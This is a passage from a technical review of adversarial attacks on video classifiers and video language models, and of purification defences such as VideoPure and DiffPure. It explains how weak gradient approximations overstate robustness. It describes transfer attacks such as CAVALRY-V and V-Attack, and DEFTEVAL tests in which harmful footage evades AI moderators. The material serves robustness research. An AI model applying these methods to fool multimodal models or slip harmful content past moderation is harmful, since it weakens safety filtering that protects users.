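VideoPure's adjustment step could make the attacker's approximate gradient less accurate by reversing the perturbation. Suppose an attacker raises one value in the encoded clip by 10, and denoising reduces the change to 2. The spatial part of the adjustment then moves the result away from the incoming value. If it moves by half of the remaining difference of 8, the change becomes 2 − 4 = −2. The approximate gradient is computed as if raising the input also raises the output, so each step could lower the loss instead of raising it. An attacker with the exact gradient would step in the opposite direction.

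Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their ablation results are consistent with it. With only the new inversion and the vote, accuracy under PGD with BPDA was 69.3%. Adding the spatial part of the adjustment raised it to 100%.

More careful attacks were also more effective. DiffAttack, which estimates the gradient through the diffusion process, lowered accuracy to 63–89% across the four combinations, compared with 90–100% for PGD with BPDA. On 30 videos, AutoAttack with BPDA lowered accuracy to 73.3% with VideoPure and 26.7% with DiffPure.

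Even DiffAttack may have missed part of VideoPure's gradient. The adjustment step uses a gradient that depends on the input video, so an exact attack has to differentiate that gradient again. Unless the tester requests this second derivative, standard software leaves it out and computes the attack's gradient as if the adjustment did not depend on the video.

### What happened to diffusion purification on images

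Researchers have examined these problems more closely on still images. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) analysed early tests of diffusion defences and recommended a more reliable procedure. It found that attacks using approximate gradients were weaker than PGD with the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) then tested DiffPure with full gradients, many random draws and many attack steps, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%.

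*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identified a problem with averaging gradients over DiffPure's random draws. Some draws share a weakness that one perturbation can exploit. Others need different perturbations, and the gradients from these draws pull the average away from the shared weakness. The DiffHammer attack estimates which draws share the weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

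*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the software that earlier studies had used to compute gradients. In some cases, rounding had probably made the diffusion model run at slightly different time steps on the backward pass. *DiffBreak* corrected the errors and tested again.

The table combines results from *DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier. The first column of results gives the average accuracy over single random purifications. The second accounts for repeated uploads by counting an image as correct only if all ten purifications give the right label. The third uses a majority vote over the ten.

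| Attack and study | Single purification | All ten correct | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, *DiffHammer* | 70.7 | 36.7 | – |
| PGD with gradients through DiffPure, *DiffHammer* | 52.7 | 31.1 | – |
| DiffHammer attack, *DiffHammer* | 42.5 | 22.7 | – |
| BPDA, *DiffBreak* | – | 32.8 | 72.3 |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients, *DiffBreak* | – | 17.2 | 39.5 |

In both studies, BPDA attacks made DiffPure look more robust than it was. With a majority vote, DiffPure scored 72.3% under BPDA but 39.5% with corrected gradients. VideoPure also relies on a vote, and its best scores under adaptive attack were against attacks that used BPDA.

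Wang, Fu and colleagues also tried techniques from transfer attacks, treating each random purification as a different model. Input diversity and translation invariance, both with momentum, lowered DiffPure's single-purification accuracy to about 45%, further than ordinary PGD did. In most of their tests, putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robustness.

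Part of DiffPure's remaining protection comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined attackers who know the defence's random draws, and concluded that diffusion purification mainly relies on randomness to avoid harmful directions and does little to remove perturbations. VideoPure lacks this randomness because its inversion and denoising are both deterministic.

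Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which survive added noise better than fine detail does. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with majority voting. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the attack limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure, instead of using the usual limit on the change to each pixel.

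MimicDiffusion, a newer defence, failed for a reason that could also apply to VideoPure. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Its original tests left out the gradient through that guidance and measured 92% robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, fewer than 5% of attacked images were labelled correctly on all 128 purifications, and 26–28% were labelled correctly by majority vote.

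Some later defences may be stronger. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the low-frequency attack reduces the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0%, but reports substantially higher accuracy for its own purifier. This purifier also stayed robust against perturbations built using DiffPure, so an attack prepared for one diffusion defence does not necessarily defeat another.

Kassis and colleagues tested only images, but they expect video purification to have the same weaknesses because their argument depends on the diffusion process, not the type of data. For a transfer attacker, the first obstacle would be the computation required, since each attack step has to run through a large video model. Access would be less of a problem because VideoPure uses a public diffusion model without further training, so the attacker can put the same defence in front of their own source model.

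## Video language models and the limits of altering sampled frames

VideoPure and the other video defences were designed for classifiers that take a short, continuous clip. A video language model answers questions about much longer videos, but usually receives only a few widely spaced frames from each. These frames capture little of the smooth motion that some defences rely on, and cleaning them cannot restore frames that the system never sampled.

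### From a long video to a written answer

A video language model turns a video and a question into an answer in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The system picks a fixed number of frames, such as 32. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, distinguish three ways to do this. Uniform sampling takes frames at equal intervals, similarity-based sampling drops near-duplicates from a larger set, and prompt-guided sampling favours frames that match the question.
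2. **Encode.** A vision encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns each frame into tokens, one per patch.
3. **Compress.** An adapter reduces the number of tokens and converts them into a form that the language model can process.
4. **Answer.** The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer.

Compressing visual tokens saves a lot of computation. With 336-pixel frames and 14-pixel patches, an encoder produces 24 × 24 = 576 tokens per frame, or 18,432 for 32 frames. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of tokens reduces the total to 4,608.

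Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIDDoS* that sampling and averaging dilute perturbations before they reach the language model. Suppose a perturbation changes one feature by +2, −2, +2 and −2 in the four tokens of a block. The changes cancel when the tokens are averaged, whereas raising all four by 2 would raise the average by 2. But if the attacker's source model also averages its tokens, its gradient accounts for the averaging, so the attack favours changes that survive it.

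### Frames that are seconds apart

At 30 frames a second, the clips in Wei and colleagues' tests covered about two seconds, with a fifteenth of a second between the frames the classifier received. A system that samples 32 evenly spaced frames from a six-minute video leaves nearly 12 seconds between them.

VideoPure estimates how objects move between neighbouring frames. If those frames are 12 seconds apart, the video may have cut to another scene between them, and the estimate then doesn't correspond to any real motion, as Zhu and colleagues point out. VideoPure also reuses the first frame's predicted noise for all the others, which may work badly when the frames show different scenes. Defences that copy patches from neighbouring frames, or smooth across them, have a similar problem.

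Temporal shuffling must move frames only slightly to keep an action recognisable, although it does not estimate motion. Moving a frame by three places shifts it by a fifth of a second in the short clip but by about 35 seconds in the six-minute video, which is enough to change the answer to a question about what happened first.

An operator could instead clean a short, continuous clip around each sampled frame and then discard the other frames. Jiang and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds per clip for VideoPure, so cleaning 32 clips at that rate would take about four and a half minutes on one graphics card.

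Sparse sampling also makes attacks harder because the attacker usually doesn't know which frames the target will sample. The target would probably skip a single perturbed frame, so the attacker has to perturb all or most of the video. Each frame's perturbation also has to work regardless of which other frames are sampled. Meeting these requirements largely prepares the attack for frame shuffling.

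### Perturbations that transfer to video language models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, trained a network to produce such perturbations. Running a many-step attack on every frame of a long video would take too much computation, so their generator G turns each frame into a perturbation in one pass. They trained it to maximise

λ₁ · L_text + λ₂ · L_vision + λ₃ · L_aux,

where the λs are fixed weights. L_text is minus the log of the probability that the source model gives to the correct written answer. L_vision is the squared distance between the clean and altered frames' features in the source model's vision encoder. L_aux is the same distance in an adversarially trained image network, whose smoother features should help the perturbation transfer. The generator trained first on a very large collection of captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on videos.

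The source model was the one-billion-parameter version of InternVL-2.5, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on seven other models, using questions about videos lasting 30 seconds to six minutes. Another language model graded the answers. The table gives the average grades, and a lower grade means a more successful attack. GCMA is an older generator that uses image models to attack video classifiers, and X-Transfer adds one fixed pattern to every frame.

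| Target | No attack | GCMA | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V lowered the grades by 6–14%, about 10% on average. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% instead compares the fall in each grade with the fall under the best rival attack. On GPT-4.1 mini, CAVALRY-V lowered the grade by 0.18 and X-Transfer by 0.17.

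These effects are modest compared with those on undefended video classifiers, though grades for written answers are not directly comparable with classification accuracy. One reason they are modest is that a language model can answer some questions without the video. In one example, the attack made the target model mistake a Mercedes for a Fiat, but the model still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, apparently from general knowledge.

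GCMA had almost no effect on the five open models. This fits the earlier finding that existing attacks transferred poorly to video language models. That finding led researchers to adapt Wei and colleagues' image-to-video attack to target these models.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any defences, but their design suggests how reordering would fare. G processes each frame separately, so the perturbation on a frame depends only on that frame. If a defence puts frame π(t) of video x in position t, the model receives

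x(π(t)) + G( x(π(t)) ).

Shuffling the frames after this attack gives the same video as shuffling them first and then attacking. Shuffling can still change the model's answer, but it cannot move a perturbation to a frame or position it was not designed for. The fixed patterns used by X-Transfer and FeatureFool have the same advantage.

Wei and colleagues suggested defending against their own attack by looking for perturbations that are inconsistent over time. This would probably be harder against CAVALRY-V, which scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that the perturbation moves exactly with the objects in the video. Random noise scored −0.53 and GCMA scored −5.99.

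### The importance of a shared vision encoder

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) divides transfer to a vision-language model into two steps. The perturbation must first change the output of the target's vision encoder. That change must then persist through the adapter and the language model strongly enough to alter the answer.

The first step is much easier when the source and target use the same encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that, in tests with still images, perturbations do their harm mainly through the vision encoder, before the signal reaches the language model. Many systems use public encoders, so an attacker may already have the most important part of the target, as did the attackers who used VideoMAE against systems built on it.

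*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison, also on still images. The attack tries to make a model mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. It finds the patches whose features match the word "dog" and shifts those features towards "cat". A language model scores each answer 1 if it names only the new object, 0 if it names only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. The table gives the average scores on questions about 300 images.

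| Source of the perturbation | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL2 | DeepSeek-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses | 0.542 | 0.352 | 0.240 | 0.391 |
| Three other CLIP encoders together | 0.453 | 0.555 | 0.636 | 0.597 |

With a single source encoder, the attack worked best on LLaVA-1.5, which shares that encoder, and less than half as well on DeepSeek-VL. Using three encoders together made the attack stronger on the other three models, including GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public. Sharing an encoder helps an attacker who has only one source, but a strong attack does not require it. In CAVALRY-V's results, too, the largest proportional fall was on Qwen, not on the larger InternVL model from the source's own family. Choosing an unusual encoder makes the attack harder but does not guarantee safety.

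### Defences tested on still images

The closest measurements of defended models also come from still images. Nie and colleagues applied three simple transformations to images attacked with the three-encoder version of V-Attack, then gave the transformed images to LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | No defence | Gaussian blur | JPEG, quality 75 | Random dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.446 | 0.382 |
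| Writing captions | 0.504 | 0.417 | 0.517 | 0.454 |

On questions, blur and dropout each removed about a sixth of the attack's success, while JPEG made almost no difference. On captions, the score was slightly higher with JPEG than without it. V-Attack randomly crops and resizes the image at every step to improve transfer, which may also help it survive these transformations.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer attack that tries to make a model describe a different image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of images against five commercial models tested in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. A separate test used 100 pairs of images and six slightly older commercial models, and gave the following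 average success rates.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3 |
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits | 77.8 |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 61.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 60.5 |
| DISCO (learned purification) | 58.7 |

The median filter did about as well as the two learned methods. It is usually used to remove isolated specks, but it also smooths fine texture, which may be why it helped here. The attack still succeeded more than half the time against each of the six defences, even though the attacker had not prepared for them specifically.

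The benefit to users may be smaller than the table suggests. The attack counts as a failure whenever the model stops describing the attacker's chosen subject, even if the new description is also wrong. A defence that blurred the image beyond recognition would therefore score very well.

Malik and colleagues report a more encouraging result with random noise. They attacked a version of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, using its full gradient and a budget of 8/255. Its average accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 0%. Adding noise to the attacked images raised performance to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders, with little loss on clean images. The noise also raised the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71.

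The improvement persisted when the attacker averaged over noisy copies (EOT), but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access. Gradients can be computed exactly through added noise, so EOT with enough draws and steps should already be a fully adaptive attack. The version they ran was therefore probably too weak to measure how much the noise protects the model. They call the defence "black-box", but their attacker has the model's weights and gradients, so the basic test is gray-box.

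### Harmful footage that the model misses

Every attack so far changes pixels in the frames the model receives. Zhu and colleagues used a test framework called DEFTEVAL to study a different threat, in which someone places harmful footage in an otherwise harmless video and a video language model acting as a moderator fails to detect it. Some of these attacks keep most or all of the footage out of the sampled frames. Others leave it clearly visible in every sampled frame, but the model loses it during processing.

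A defence designed to remove small, bounded perturbations has nothing to remove in these attacks. DEFTEVAL shows where input defences no longer apply, but it does not measure how well they work against the attacks they were made for.

The position of the defence explains why it can do so little. If x_S is the set of sampled frames and q is the question, the model's answer is

h( g( D(x_S) ), q ),

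where D is the defence, g covers encoding and compression, and h is the language model. D comes after sampling, so it cannot bring back missing frames. It comes before compression, so it has no control over which details survive.

Zhu and colleagues tested 825 combinations of five models, eleven defences, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content (sexual content, crime and violence). They tested each combination on 100 videos, with 32 sampled frames per video. They used only videos that had fooled the undefended model and measured how many it flagged with the defence in place.

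The ten image defences recovered an average of 4.2% of the missed videos, and VideoPure recovered 3.4%. Random resizing and padding averaged about 3%, and its best result for any combination of model, attack and kind of content was 21%. Missing frames are only part of the problem, because recovery was lower when the footage was visible in every sampled frame (3.0%) than when the attack tried to keep it from being sampled (4.9%).

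Even these low figures may overstate how well the defences work. Some videos probably fooled the model only narrowly, so almost any change to the frames could have reversed the answer. DEFTEVAL does not include a control that replaces the defence with an arbitrary small change. It also counts a refusal to answer as a correct detection.

The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in recovery rates, the kind of content 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the choice of defence only 3.1%. The remaining 54.2% comes from particular combinations of these factors and from chance. With 100 videos per combination, sampling error would account for only about eight of those 54.2 percentage points. The choice of defence may therefore matter more for a particular model and kind of content than it does overall, although nearly all the defences recovered very little.

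Some defences also damaged the content that the moderator needed. Zhu and colleagues used a separate vision encoder to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of the harmful content before and after each defence. Where the footage was visible in every frame, VideoPure reduced the match by 29.3%, image quilting by 25.1% and DiffPure by 18.0%, while random resizing reduced it by 7.5%. The videos contained no adversarial perturbation, so these figures give some idea of how much rebuilding frames can degrade ordinary videos.

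Zhu and colleagues attribute VideoPure's failure to the gaps between sampled frames. This is plausible, but they did not test VideoPure on continuous clips. VideoPure was also no better suited than the image defences to crime and violence, the two kinds of content that depend most on motion. It recovered only 1.6% of videos with crime and 1.4% of those with violence, compared with 7.3% of those with sexual content, which a single frame often reveals.

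They tested the role of compression directly by removing or reducing it in all five models. They used DiffPure and PAD, a defence that looks for suspicious patches, against the two attacks that leave the footage visible. Average recovery rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table shows each model's average recovery in the main experiment, followed by the change in percentage points with less compression.

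| Model | Main experiment (%) | Change, sexual content | Change, crime | Change, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 32B | 8.2 | +14.8 | +17.0 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9 | +28.0 | +4.8 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 2.4 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video 8B | 2.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 0.1 | +6.8 | +6.5 | +0.2 |

The two models with the highest recovery in the main experiment gained the most. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaker models' encoders never captured the harmful content in a usable form. LLaVA-NeXT-Video fits this explanation poorly, because it had detected almost nothing before and still gained more than six points on two kinds of content.

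The experiment did not test the same models with less compression and no defence, so the defences may have contributed little to the gains. Even with the change, the models missed 89% of the videos. For the LLaVA models, removing the averaging step also gives the language model four times as many visual tokens to process.
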